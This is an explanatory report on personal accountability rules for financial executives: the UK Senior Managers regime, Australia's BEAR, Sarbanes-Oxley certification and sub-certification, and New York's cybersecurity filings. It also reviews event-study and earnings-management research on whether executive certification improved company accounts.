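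Research on bankers' pay suggests that a better test would measure more than compliance. From 2014 the European Union limited bankers' bonuses, partly to discourage risk-taking. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* found that banks made up for the limit by raising fixed pay, and found no reduction in risk, though its evidence on risk was only suggestive. Checking only whether banks obeyed the limit would have made the rule look successful.

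The UK scrapped its limit on bankers' bonuses on October 31, 2023, a week after announcing the decision. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) uses this sudden change to study the limit's effects. The SMCR has never been removed in this way, but part of it soon might be. If formal certification stops in 2027 as planned, researchers could check whether misconduct rises among the people who now hold certificates. They would need firms' reports of conduct breaches, which is a good reason for the regulators to keep requiring those reports once the Act no longer does.

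### Australia's version

Australia introduced a similar law, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, two years after the UK. As in the UK, banks had to give each senior executive and director specific responsibilities. The law covered large banks from July 2018 and smaller ones from July 2019, and a broader Financial Accountability Regime has since replaced it.

In conference slides, Sheedy, a risk governance specialist at Macquarie University in Australia, draws on psychology experiments to explain why naming someone might work. When people expect someone to evaluate their decisions, and to reward or punish them for the result, they tend to look for more information, consider objections and try harder. Sheedy hypothesizes that executives who feel accountable will take risk management seriously, and that junior staff will copy them until it becomes normal.

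Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) tested this in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, using a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organisations. They concluded that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable, which led them to manage risk more actively and carefully. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), an earlier account of the research, reports less groupthink in committees, because members knew that individuals would answer for the decisions. It also reports that senior managers consulted their risk and compliance staff more often, and that directors found it easier to work out whom to question.

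This is better evidence than a regulator's survey of the firms it supervises, but it has weaknesses. The interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and assurance. They are well placed to see whether colleagues have become more careful, but they also gain influence from a rule that makes colleagues consult them. Only 18 of the 41 were accountable under the regime. The benefits were larger at banks that had embraced the rules, and those banks may have been better run to begin with.

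Like the researchers, the Australian banking regulator, APRA, credited the law with making it clearer who was accountable for what, after reviewing three of the largest banks. It is less clear that executives can judge how well their banks manage risk. When APRA surveyed risk culture, executives and ordinary employees gave noticeably different answers, according to *Bank risk culture* by the law firm Mallesons.

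The effects of Australia's law are as hard to establish as those of the UK's. For a year the law covered only large banks, but a public inquiry into misconduct, the Hayne Royal Commission, was under way for much of that time and would have put pressure on banks anyway. After a money-laundering scandal broke at Westpac in late 2019, other banks reviewed their controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh thinks the regime strengthened this response, because executives who were personally responsible feared the same fate and approved spending they might once have refused. That is plausible, though such a scandal would have alarmed them under any rules.

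Canestrari-Soh also warned that the effect might fade as people forgot the scandals. Hickman and Brener's interviewees described something like this in the UK, where firms worked frantically on the new regime in 2016 and regulators later turned their attention elsewhere. Sheedy's theory, which depends on executives expecting someone to judge them, would predict this. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) had already concluded that inconsistent messages and indecisive application were holding the regime back. *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023), a blog post about Hickman's recent research, described the regime as suitable in principle but falling short in practice.

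Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore have adopted related rules, but they too have had little opportunity to see whether the rules reduce misconduct. The spread of such regimes mainly shows that other governments liked the idea, though HM Treasury treats it as a sign that the UK regime works.

### Defensive paperwork

The most common criticism is that the regime leads managers to protect themselves. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk, and a "cover your back" mentality that can limit innovation. In Australia, the drawback interviewees mentioned most was the work of documenting that they had taken reasonable steps. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some of them blamed uncertainty about how much they were supposed to write down.

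This argument has some merit, but the same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Parliament wanted bankers to take fewer foolish risks, so more caution was partly the intention. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that UK Finance presented the increased caution as good news after surveying 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. Nobody has established whether banks gave up bad risks or good ones. A bank also becomes more cautious when it stops lending to sound small businesses because no manager wants to approve the loans, and the surveys don't distinguish this from avoiding bad risks.

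Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* reported that many bank employees were passing concerns up to their superiors defensively. Their motive matters less than the result, because a trader who does this purely for self-protection has still told someone who can act. The practice becomes harmful if managers receive so many warnings that they stop reading them, or if managers refer every decision upwards. The second problem seems to be uncommon, since 93% of firms told the PRA that people at the right level were making decisions.

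Some firms also described a culture of fear early on, but told the FCA it had largely disappeared by the time of its review. Canestrari-Soh found little evidence of excessive fear or stress in Australia.

The cost to firms is easier to measure, at about £430 million a year. On a very rough calculation, the regime would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another £133 billion bank rescue by a third of a percentage point. This makes the regime look better than it should in some ways, because the state got much of its money back and many of the firms that bear the cost are too small to cause a crisis. But it also leaves out the damage a crisis does to everyone else and any benefit from treating customers better, both of which would count in the regime's favour. An effect large enough to justify the cost could easily be too small for researchers to detect.

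In a news report on bank pay, Cruise and White found that the fixed costs of compliance hit small new banks harder than established ones. In the PRA's survey, 79% of firms considered the regime proportionate to their size and complexity, but smaller firms were less likely to agree.

### Recruitment

For the most part, good candidates did not refuse senior jobs under the regime, though many people had expected them to before it began. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said that the regime had not made any senior role difficult to fill. Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear that it had had little effect on recruitment, and their interviewees did not support the story that candidates were demanding "danger money". Canestrari-Soh found little evidence of recruitment problems in Australia either.

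The SMCR deliberately required regulators to approve fewer people, so the early fall in the number of people on the Financial Services Register is less alarming than it looks. Pinsent Masons reported that the number had fallen by 35,000, or about a fifth, by August 2016. At banks and insurers, the old rules had covered close to 14,800 people in senior roles, compared with about 7,850 roles under the SMCR.

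The regime does seem to make certain groups harder to recruit. Some firms told the PRA that fewer people were willing to become non-executive directors, a part-time job that carries legal exposure. A few had trouble finding heads of operations because the role is so broad, and others struggled to recruit technology specialists from outside finance, partly because every industry wanted them. Several firms told HM Treasury in 2025 that individual accountability deters international candidates, particularly Americans. They also blamed slow approvals, foreign reference checks and the UK's rules on delaying bonuses. The government can fix some of these problems without weakening anyone's responsibilities.

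These surveys miss people who never applied, because firms know only who turned down an offer. *Held to account*, a report by the investment industry association AIMA, found evidence that some future leaders will decide against senior roles because of the personal accountability. The PRA had too little data to judge whether the regime was discouraging outsiders from applying. Some of those who stayed away may also be people the regime should deter, such as executives who wanted the salary but not the responsibility.

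## How the Sarbanes-Oxley certification works

The SMCR covers most of what a senior manager does, and each bank writes its own statements and map. Sarbanes-Oxley certificates are much narrower, covering only the periodic reports that a company publishes for investors. The regulator also supplies the wording, so companies have almost no choice in what the certificates say.

A US company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, files three quarterly reports and one annual report a year. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify all four. The rule applies to companies of every size, and to the annual reports of foreign companies. Under the U.S. Code, a company cannot weaken the obligation by moving its legal home abroad. The eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, the government's online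 edition of the rule, bars officers from having someone else sign for them, even under a power of attorney.

Some companies may soon certify only twice a year. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting US companies replace their quarterly reports with a half-yearly one. That report would need the same certificates, according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*. The change was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised the SEC for overstating the benefits.

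### What the two officers sign

Section 302 of the Act told the SEC to write a certification rule within 30 days. The result was Rule 13a-14, which the agency explained in the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). Congress had listed what each officer must certify:

- Review: the officer has reviewed the report.
- Accuracy: based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing material that would make it misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.
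- Fair presentation: based on the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects.
- Controls: the two officers are responsible for the company's controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated whether they work, and have put their conclusions in the report.
- Problems: they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving managers or other employees with a significant role in them.
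- Changes: they have indicated in the report whether the controls have changed significantly.

Each officer signs a separate copy in the first person. In Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, for example, the finance chief certifies that "I have reviewed this quarterly report". Bernard Ebbers signed WorldCom's annual reports without reading them in full, which could now be enough to make an officer's certification false. Officers may not change the prescribed wording, even in ways that seem trivial.

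An officer who certifies that a report fairly presents the company's finances promises more than compliance with the accounting rules. The SEC thought Congress wanted the financial information as a whole to be accurate and complete, which includes choosing suitable accounting policies and adding any other information investors need for a true picture. An officer therefore cannot defend a misleading report just by showing that every entry followed the rules.

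The duty to disclose fraud applies however small the amount. If the accountant who approves payments at a factory steals $900, the officers must tell the auditors and the audit committee, though they need not tell the public. The sum is too small to matter to investors, but a dishonest person in that job makes the factory's other figures less trustworthy.

The SEC estimated that certification would add five hours of work to each foreign company's annual report, for "reading and thinking critically" about it. Companies soon found that the harder part was giving the two officers good reason to believe what they were signing.

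### The certificate with criminal penalties

Section 906 of the Act requires another certificate with every periodic report that contains financial statements. The certificate is short, and the two officers may sign a single copy. They certify that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. The statute does not include the words "based on the officer's knowledge", so the certification is not limited to what the officers know.

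The punishment is not absolute, however. An officer who signs in good faith commits no crime under section 906 if the report later turns out to be wrong. The U.S. Code has two tiers of penalty, both of which require the officer to know that the report falls short:

- An officer who certifies the report knowing this faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.
- An officer who does so willfully faces a fine of up to $5 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

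Section 906 does not define "willfully". In American criminal law the word often means that the person knew their conduct was unlawful, though its meaning varies with the context. On that reading, a finance chief who knows that the report overstates revenue is in the lower tier, and one who also knows that certifying it is illegal is in the higher. Few finance chiefs could plausibly claim to know about the overstatement but not that certifying it was illegal, so there is little practical difference between the tiers' knowledge requirements.

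The section penalises only officers who certify falsely, although its heading refers to failure to certify. An officer who refuses to sign commits no offence under it, but the company then cannot file a complete report, and investors will want to know why. This gives a worried finance chief some leverage over a chief executive who wants the accounts out on time.

At first it was sometimes hard to check that officers had signed, because companies submitted section 906 certificates in at least five ways, including as private letters to the SEC. After discussions with the Justice Department, the SEC issued *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003), which required companies to attach both certificates to their reports as exhibits.

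### Where ignorance still works as a defence

If a report overstates profit by $50 million and the chief executive does not know, the chief executive's section 302 statements on accuracy and fair presentation are still true, because they describe only what the chief executive knew. The SEC wrote that it did not intend this limit to change officers' existing obligations.

The statements about controls are not limited to what the officers know. The officers certify that they have designed procedures to bring them material information and have evaluated those procedures. The chief executive who never heard about the $50 million must therefore explain how the company was supposed to find out about it. If no procedure existed, the certificate was false regardless of what the chief executive knew about the profit.

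The SEC defined these controls broadly. They cover everything a company must disclose, not only its accounts, so they should also pick up a lawsuit or the loss of a major customer. But the SEC did not require particular procedures, and even sensible ones can fail when employees lie. An officer who had reasonable controls and honestly thought they worked still has a good defence.

Scholars and judges have disagreed about how much the certificates weaken an officer's plea of ignorance. Asare, Cunningham and Wright (2007) argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that weakening that plea was the main practical purpose of section 906, because a prosecutor can confront the officer with specific statements the officer signed. Judges in investors' fraud lawsuits gave the certificates less weight. The investors have to show that the officer intended to deceive them or was severely reckless, and a 1995 law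 requires them to set out facts that strongly suggest this before the case can go ahead.

In *SOX 302 Certifications*, the lawyer Zito describes several cases in which investors tried to use a wrong certificate as evidence of fraud. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a wrong certificate suggests fraud only if glaring irregularities or other "red flags" gave the officer reason to know or suspect that the accounts were false. Otherwise, the court reasoned, any accounting error could support a claim of fraud. Another appeals court agreed a year later. In a case in Washington State, investors argued that Congress had meant to abolish the "head-in-the-sand" defence. The judge accepted that the certificate made it somewhat easier to infer deliberate recklessness, but still dismissed the claim.

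In a private fraud suit, the certificate adds little unless the officer missed a warning. The SEC's civil powers may go further, because some lawyers interpret the certification rule as covering negligence too.

*Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), a law review comment, called the two certificates redundant and proposed replacing them with one. The new certificate would be backed by criminal penalties for recklessness, which section 906 does not punish. The drawback is that a jury would have to decide, years later, which of the many warnings a finance chief received had been serious.

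### The annual assessment and the recovery of pay

Section 404 also concerns controls, but it requires an annual report from management as a whole rather than the personal certifications that section 302 requires from two officers every quarter. Management must name the framework it used to judge the company's controls over financial reporting and say whether those controls were effective at the end of the year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on that assessment.

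The auditor's check matters because the officers are otherwise assessing their own work, and Asare and colleagues expected them to assess it generously. In the first year, auditors found the controls inadequate at 316 of the larger companies, and management agreed every time. Managers may have been frank, or they may have given in when they saw that the auditor would not change its conclusion.

The U.S. Code already exempts smaller companies from the auditor's check, and the SEC has proposed exempting many more. According to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*, the proposal would keep the requirement only for the largest group of companies and raise that group's threshold from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly traded shares. SEC estimates cited in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*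 show that about 81% of some 6,000 companies would then be exempt, though they account for only 6.5% of the total value of such shares. Investors in those companies would have to rely more on the two officers' own statements about the controls.

Section 304, which can require the two officers to return bonuses and share profits to the company, applies regardless of what they certified or knew. The text does not require the misconduct to be the officer's own, so an honest chief executive can owe the money because of someone else's fraud. The SEC may exempt officers from repaying. Asare and colleagues thought the rule would also discourage poor accounting caused by haste or carelessness, since it removes some of the reward for overstated results.

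### An invented case: a sale that was not a sale

Suppose a manufacturer, Larkin Industrial, owns a subsidiary in Ohio that makes pumps. On December 29 the subsidiary's sales manager books an $8 million order. In a private e-mail, the manager has promised the customer that it can return everything in February, and both expect that it will. Larkin should not count the order as revenue, but the accountants in Ohio see only the purchase order, so they count it. The extra revenue is enough to turn a disappointing quarter into a good one.

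The chief executive and finance chief work 600 miles away and have never heard of this customer. Section 302 requires them to have controls that bring them material information from subsidiaries, and like many companies Larkin does this partly through sub-certification, in which junior managers sign statements to their superiors:

1. The sales manager signs a form stating that there are no side agreements with customers.
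2. The subsidiary's controller, its head accountant, relies on that form and certifies the subsidiary's figures to the division's finance head.
3. The finance head, who has similar statements from eight other subsidiaries, certifies the whole division's figures to headquarters.
4. A committee at headquarters reviews the statements and the draft report. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002 but did not require them.
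5. The finance chief and the chief executive sign the certificates, and Larkin files the report with the false $8 million in it.

If the fraud is discovered in March, the two officers are in a fairly strong position. They did not know about the e-mail, so they have not committed a crime under section 906, and their statements on accuracy were true as far as they knew. Their statement about controls also looks defensible, because Larkin asked the sales manager the right question and the manager lied. They may still lose their bonuses if Larkin has to correct its accounts. The sales manager has not broken section 302, which binds only the two top officers, but could be fired and charged with fraud.

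Suppose the Ohio controller had heard a rumour about the e-mail and written it on the form as an exception, but the division's finance head, who had promised headquarters a good quarter, had dismissed it as gossip and sent up a clean statement. The exception would not have reached headquarters. If headquarters had collected every original form, its committee would have seen the exception, and an officer who signed after reading it would have ignored the kind of red flag that courts look for.

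### Whether sub-certification informs or protects the people at the top

The law does not require sub-certification. Zito says lawyers, accountants and consultants invented it to support the top officers' certificates and to protect those officers. Asare and colleagues considered it the main practical effect of sections 302 and 906.

Requiring employees to sign certifications can move information upward, because someone who would never volunteer bad news to the chief executive has to answer a written question on a fixed date. Sherron Watkins kept what she had found at Enron from Jeffrey Skilling because she thought she would lose her job if she told him. A form would not have removed that fear, but it would have made silence harder, because she would have had to report the problem, refuse to sign, or sign a false statement. Employees also gain some protection by reporting a problem, since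 their superiors can no longer say that nobody told them.

Clean forms are useful to executives even when they contain no information. An officer with 40 clean signatures can argue there were no red flags, whereas one whose staff reported six exceptions has to investigate all six or explain why not. This gives executives a reason to prefer vague forms that everyone will sign. Zito wrote in 2007 that the forms were becoming more detailed and complex every year, and questioned whether broad, legalistic ones were of any use. He also doubted that relying on the forms would be enough for an officer to escape liability after a correction to the accounts.

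Zito cites Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, as an example of failure. The SEC alleged that its senior executives had exploited a loophole in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to meet earnings targets, and had not told investors. Those executives, who were mainly responsible for the company's financial reporting, had signed sub-certifications. Tenet paid $10 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Zito concluded that, if the purpose of certification was to prevent false reporting, it had "failed miserably" there. That is fair, but sub-certification passes what junior people know up to senior people, so it was never likely to stop a scheme that senior people already knew about. Tenet is therefore poor evidence on whether it would catch misconduct by junior employees.

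Whether the forms inform the top officers or merely protect them probably depends on how a company writes the forms and what it does with the answers. It is much better to ask a manager "Did you promise any customer that it could return goods?" than to ask whether the manager "complied with company policy in all material respects". It also helps if headquarters sees the exceptions before a middle manager can edit them. The law does not let the top officers delegate their duty, and only they certify the report to the public, however many subordinates have signed forms.

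### New York's cybersecurity filing

New York requires a similar certification for a technical risk, cybersecurity. The New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state, adopted the rules, known as Part 500, in March 2017. Companies had to certify each year that they complied, but at first neither the chief executive nor the chief information security officer, who runs the company's defences against hackers, had to sign. Amendments now require both signatures, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The regulator wants both people to have "active involvement with cybersecurity compliance" (quoted by BakerHostetler, another law firm).

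Under the current text, a company must file by April 15 either a certification that it materially complied with the rules during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. According to the law blog Byte Back, the acknowledgment must identify the sections the company failed to meet, describe the extent of the failure, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete. The highest-ranking executive and the security chief sign the filing, and the company keeps the supporting records for five years. According to the law firm Cooley, the 2026 filing was the first to cover all the amendments, which include rules on listing the company's computer assets and on making users prove their identity in more than one way.

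The New York certificate is stricter than section 302 in one respect, because it is not limited to what the signers know. They must base it on records good enough to demonstrate compliance, which may include statements from employees and suppliers, so sub-certification can be used here too. Requiring both the chief executive and the security chief to sign also makes sense, because it gives them a reason to discuss problems before the filing is due in April. For example, a security chief may know that half the company's old servers are unprotected but have no money to replace them, while the chief executive who controls the money doesn't know about the problem.

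The acknowledgment is the best part of the design. A company that can only certify compliance or miss the deadline will be tempted to certify even if it hasn't complied. New York lets the company admit noncompliance instead, although it must do so in writing to the regulator that could punish it.

The two signatures mean less at small firms. Most members of Big I New York, the state's association of independent insurance agents, have no security chief. *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, published by the association, tells them that anyone who runs both the agency and its cybersecurity must sign in both spaces. About 92% of the members qualify for a limited exemption and answer only for the sections that apply to them. At firms of any size, the signers certify that the company met the requirements of Part 500. Hackers can still break into a company that met them all,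 but compliance is easier to establish than whether the company's systems are secure.

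## Whether certification improved company accounts

American companies inflated their profits less after 2002, at least for a few years. Certification may have contributed, but it was introduced with so many other reforms that nobody has worked out how much. The best chance to study its effect separately came in the summer of 2002, when the SEC made the heads of large companies swear that their accounts were accurate, shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

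### The order of June 2002

On June 27, 2002, two days after WorldCom disclosed its fraud, the SEC sent an order to 947 companies, each with revenue of more than $1.2 billion the year before. Each company's chief executive and finance chief had to swear that its latest annual report and the quarterly reports since then were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. Most had until August 14.

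*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) reports that more than 95% of the companies with the August deadline certified their financial statements on time. Those that failed to certify were either bankrupt or already known to have accounting problems.

The order lets researchers compare companies that had to certify their reports with companies that did not. Only large companies had to certify for about two months, until the SEC extended the requirement to all public companies on August 29. But the executives were mostly swearing to reports that their companies had already published. Share prices that summer can therefore show whether investors learned anything new about those reports from the certifications, though they are much weaker evidence of whether executives prepare better accounts when they know they will have to sign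 them.

### How an event study works

Several groups of researchers used event studies, which test whether share prices moved unusually when some piece of news came out. The researchers first use several months of earlier prices to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. They then calculate the abnormal return, which is the part of the day's movement that the market does not explain:

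abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and a is their usual daily return when the market is flat. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day the company certifies, its shares should rise by 1.2%. If they rise by 2% instead, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

That 0.8% could have many causes, such as a new contract or a takeover rumour. Researchers average the abnormal returns of many companies so that unrelated news mostly cancels out. They then calculate the probability that chance alone would produce an average that large.

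### What happened to share prices

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant market reaction when companies certified, and none around August 15 at companies that had missed the deadline. They called certification a "non-event" for both groups. Haslem explained in Yeager's *FSU researcher*, a university news article, that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". This is plausible, since investors would already have known that a bankrupt company was in trouble.

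#### Gains at banks

Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 40 of the largest American banking groups and got a different result. On the day a bank certified, its shares rose on average only 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which could easily have been chance. But the ten banks in the sample that certified by August 9 gained 0.8% to 1.0%, and the first two, which certified on July 31, gained more than 2%.

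Shares in the other banks also rose on July 31, by about half a percent or slightly more. Hirtle suggests that once two banks had signed, investors expected the rest to follow, so the later signatures gave them no new information. Adding each bank's gain on July 31 to its gain on its own certification day gives a total of 0.85% to 1.0%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

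The gains were larger at banks that outsiders find hard to judge. Hirtle found that a bank with relatively many loans and securities held for sale, which a bank can quickly swap for riskier ones, gained 0.86 percentage points more than a bank with relatively few. Banks also gained more if they had more bad loans or if the two main credit rating agencies had rated their debt differently. These results are consistent with the signatures reassuring investors who had doubted the accounts, although some other measures of how hard a bank is to judge, such as disagreement among analysts, showed no clear relationship with the gains.

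The comparison with banks outside the order is weaker than it first appears. The 25 next-largest banks, which did not yet have to certify, gained an average of 0.9% to 1.3% over the same certification dates, about as much as the gain that Hirtle attributes to certification. Hirtle reports that these banks had no significant abnormal return, but that is because the figure is a sum of eight days of returns and therefore very noisy.

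Comparing the banks on July 31 alone is fairer. That day the 25 banks gained 0.2% to 0.3%, while the 14 smaller banks covered by the order gained 0.7% to 0.8%. The gap of half a percentage point is suggestive but far from conclusive, because it comes from a single day and one group was so small.

Hirtle also found that analysts' profit forecasts for the certifying banks moved closer together over the next year or so, compared with forecasts for the other 25, and took this as a sign of lasting benefit. But those 25 banks also had to certify from the end of August 2002, so both groups were signing throughout the later period and signing can't easily explain the difference.

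#### Larger movements in both directions

Griffin and Lont (2003) objected in *Taking the Oath* that averaging gains and losses can hide a reaction. If half the companies' shares rise by 2% and half fall by 2%, the average is zero even though investors have responded. Griffin and Lont therefore measured how far each company's shares moved relative to the market, regardless of direction. For 645 companies covered by the order, they compared these moves with the same companies' moves around similar filings from 1995 to 2001.

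Prices moved unusually far in the three days around each of four events: the order, the passage of the Act on July 25, the SEC's August 2 proposal to extend certification to everyone, and the August 14 deadline. On August 14 the average movement was 72.5% larger than on the equivalent day in earlier years. After controlling for other influences, the researchers found no such effect for certificates filed on other days.

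These movements do not show that investors welcomed the certificates. Griffin and Lont interpret them as a sign of uncertainty about what the new rules would mean, and Griffin warned the SEC that if the uncertainty lasted, companies might have to pay more to raise money. Some of the dates also coincide with other news. The three days around the order include June 26, the first trading day after WorldCom's disclosure, when investors had good reason to reconsider every company's accounts. The news on July 25 concerned the whole Act, of which certification was only one part.

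#### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Bhattacharya and colleagues looked mainly for an average gain or loss, while Griffin and Lont looked for movement of any kind. Shares in certifying companies did unusually well on August 8 and 14 and unusually badly on August 12 and 13, so an average over all the dates would be close to zero.

The results also depended on which period was treated as "normal". Bhattacharya and colleagues tested for larger price movements by comparing each certification day with a period running from 75 days before it to 10 days after. That period included the order and the passage of the Act, so it was already turbulent and made August look calmer by comparison. Griffin and Lont got similar results when they used the same method, which suggests that the two teams disagreed because of their methods rather than their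 data. Even the earlier team's figures show unusual movement on August 14.

Hirtle's result is also consistent with a finding of no average effect. If the 40 banks gained 1% and no other company gained anything, the average across 688 companies would be about 0.06%, far too small for an event study to detect.

Other researchers did find gains across industries. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose executives certified under the order. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, report the same for 833 companies, using only the day of certification. Their study deserves little weight because it has no comparison group and probably contains a calculation error. It gives an average reaction of 125 on a scale where ordinary daily movements are typically about 1.

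Together, the event studies suggest that investors learned little from the signatures about most companies, but may have learned something about companies whose accounts they already found hard to trust. A signature can't do much to distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones when nearly everyone signs, but a voluntary signature might be more informative. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that chose to include a certificate were less likely to inflate their profits. But the certificate may not have made them honest, since executives with nothing to hide are more willing to sign.

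### Looking for inflated profits in the accounts

Even if the signatures of August 2002 gave no new information, executives may have prepared later accounts more carefully because they had to sign them. Accounting researchers look for this effect in the accounts, mostly by studying accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash it takes in.

Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement. Suppose a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customers will pay in March. The sale counts towards December's profit before any cash arrives, so managers have to estimate what share of the $10 million will never be paid. If they lower that estimate from 5% to 2%, profit rises by $300,000 even though nothing in the business has changed.

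Nobody outside the company can observe them directly, so researchers estimate them. The usual method has three steps:

1. Subtract the cash a company earned from its operations from its profit, which gives total accruals.
2. Use other companies in the same industry and year to predict what its accruals would normally be, given its size, its growth in sales, and how much property and equipment it owns.
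3. Treat the difference between the actual and predicted accruals as discretionary.

The weakness is in the third step, because anything unusual about a company ends up in the discretionary part. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) checked 12 companies with very high discretionary accruals. More than half had written off large losses on assets or goodwill, and the others had merged or grown quickly. None of this is necessarily manipulation. But almost all the companies caught in the accounting scandals of 2000 and 2001 also had extremely high discretionary accruals, so the measure does pick up some fraud.

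#### Studies of certification

A doctoral dissertation at the University of Hawaii, *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, used this method to study the SEC's order. Discretionary accruals usually changed significantly as companies entered the certification period, but not after it. The order seemed to restrain companies that were inflating profits more than those that were understating them. It also seemed to have the most effect where discretionary accruals were large, as a useful rule would. But the result held under some ways of estimating accruals and not under another, and the dissertation found no consistent evidence that companies that certified late had been inflating their profits.

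*Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts* (Mastrolia, 2010) took the simpler approach of measuring how often companies just met or beat stock analysts' forecasts of their quarterly profit. Missing a forecast by even a cent a share can hurt the share price, so if many more companies just reach the forecast than just miss it, some have probably adjusted their figures. After the two certification rules took effect, companies became less likely to just meet or beat the forecast in the second, third and fourth quarters.

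Quarterly results are a sensible place to look for certification's effect, because executives certify accounts every quarter, while the section 404 assessment is annual. But the certification rules covered every public company, so Mastrolia could only compare companies before and after they took effect. Anything else that made executives more careful after 2002 would produce the same result.

#### From accounting adjustments to business decisions

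The best-known study of what happened to profits, by Cohen and colleagues, used data on about 8,200 companies outside the financial sector from 1987 to 2005. The size of discretionary accruals, counting both those that raised profit and those that lowered it, grew by about 0.3% of a company's assets each year. It was 2.7 percentage points above that trend in 2000 and 2001, and 1.5 points below it from 2002 to 2005. Most of the later fall was in accruals that raised profit.

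Discretionary accruals that raised profit also fell at the companies with the strongest motives to cheat. At companies that barely avoided reporting a loss, these accruals fell from 7.3% of assets before the Act to 5.2% after it. At companies that matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent a share, these accruals fell from 3.2% to 2.4%.

But managers can also raise profit by changing what the company does. They can cut research or advertising, offer discounts to bring next year's sales forward, or make more goods than the company can sell. Overproduction raises profit because it spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units, and the share assigned to unsold goods does not count as an expense until they sell. Researchers call these tactics real earnings management. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of executives said they would cut spending on things like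 research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies switched to these methods after 2002. As a share of assets, production costs were 3.2 percentage points above the earlier trend, and spending on research, advertising and overheads was 1.1 points below it. Both changes fit the theory. Cash flow, the third sign they examined, is harder to interpret because discounts and overproduction reduce it while spending cuts increase it.

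Such a switch would be a serious drawback. If a finance chief understates unpaid bills by $5 million, investors are misled, but the company is no poorer. If the chief executive cuts $5 million from a good research project, the accounts are accurate, but the company has lost something valuable. Both officers could honestly sign the certificate in the second case, because the certificate does not cover whether the company's decisions are wise. Any rule that makes an executive answer for one narrow matter gives that executive a reason to shift the problem to an area the rule does not cover.

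Later researchers have cast doubt on whether companies switched methods. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, re-examined the study and supported many of its conclusions, but had mixed success reproducing its results. They also found that the two trends depended partly on how the analysis was done, and that the link between using less of one method and more of the other was weaker after the Act.

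*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts it more directly, using data from 1996 to 2018. Real earnings management fell after the reforms and stayed lower. Accounting adjustments also fell at first but later returned to their earlier level. If this is right, the reforms did not push managers into worse business decisions, but their effect on the accounts wore off. Executives may have been careful mainly because they remembered Enron, or they may have noticed how rarely the government punished anyone for a false certificate.

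### Separating the certificate from everything else

Certification was one of several changes made at about the same time. Enron and WorldCom had shown executives that accounting fraud could destroy a company, and investors and auditors were examining accounts more closely. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002. The Act set up a board to inspect auditors and limited the other work auditors could do for the companies they audited. From late 2004, section 404 also required larger companies to have an auditor check their controls.

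*The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior* (Wilson, 2006) lists three reasons why adjusting accruals probably became riskier: executives faced more legal liability, auditors were more independent, and the public was more alert to aggressive accounting. Of these, only executives' legal liability has much to do with certification.

Executives' pay is another possible cause. Cohen and colleagues found that managers with more stock options they could not yet cash in made larger accounting adjustments, and that options had grown to as much as 45% of top executives' pay by 2001. Once they took pay into account, 2000 and 2001 no longer stood out for unusually large adjustments, but the fall after 2002 remained. They did not credit that fall to the Act alone.

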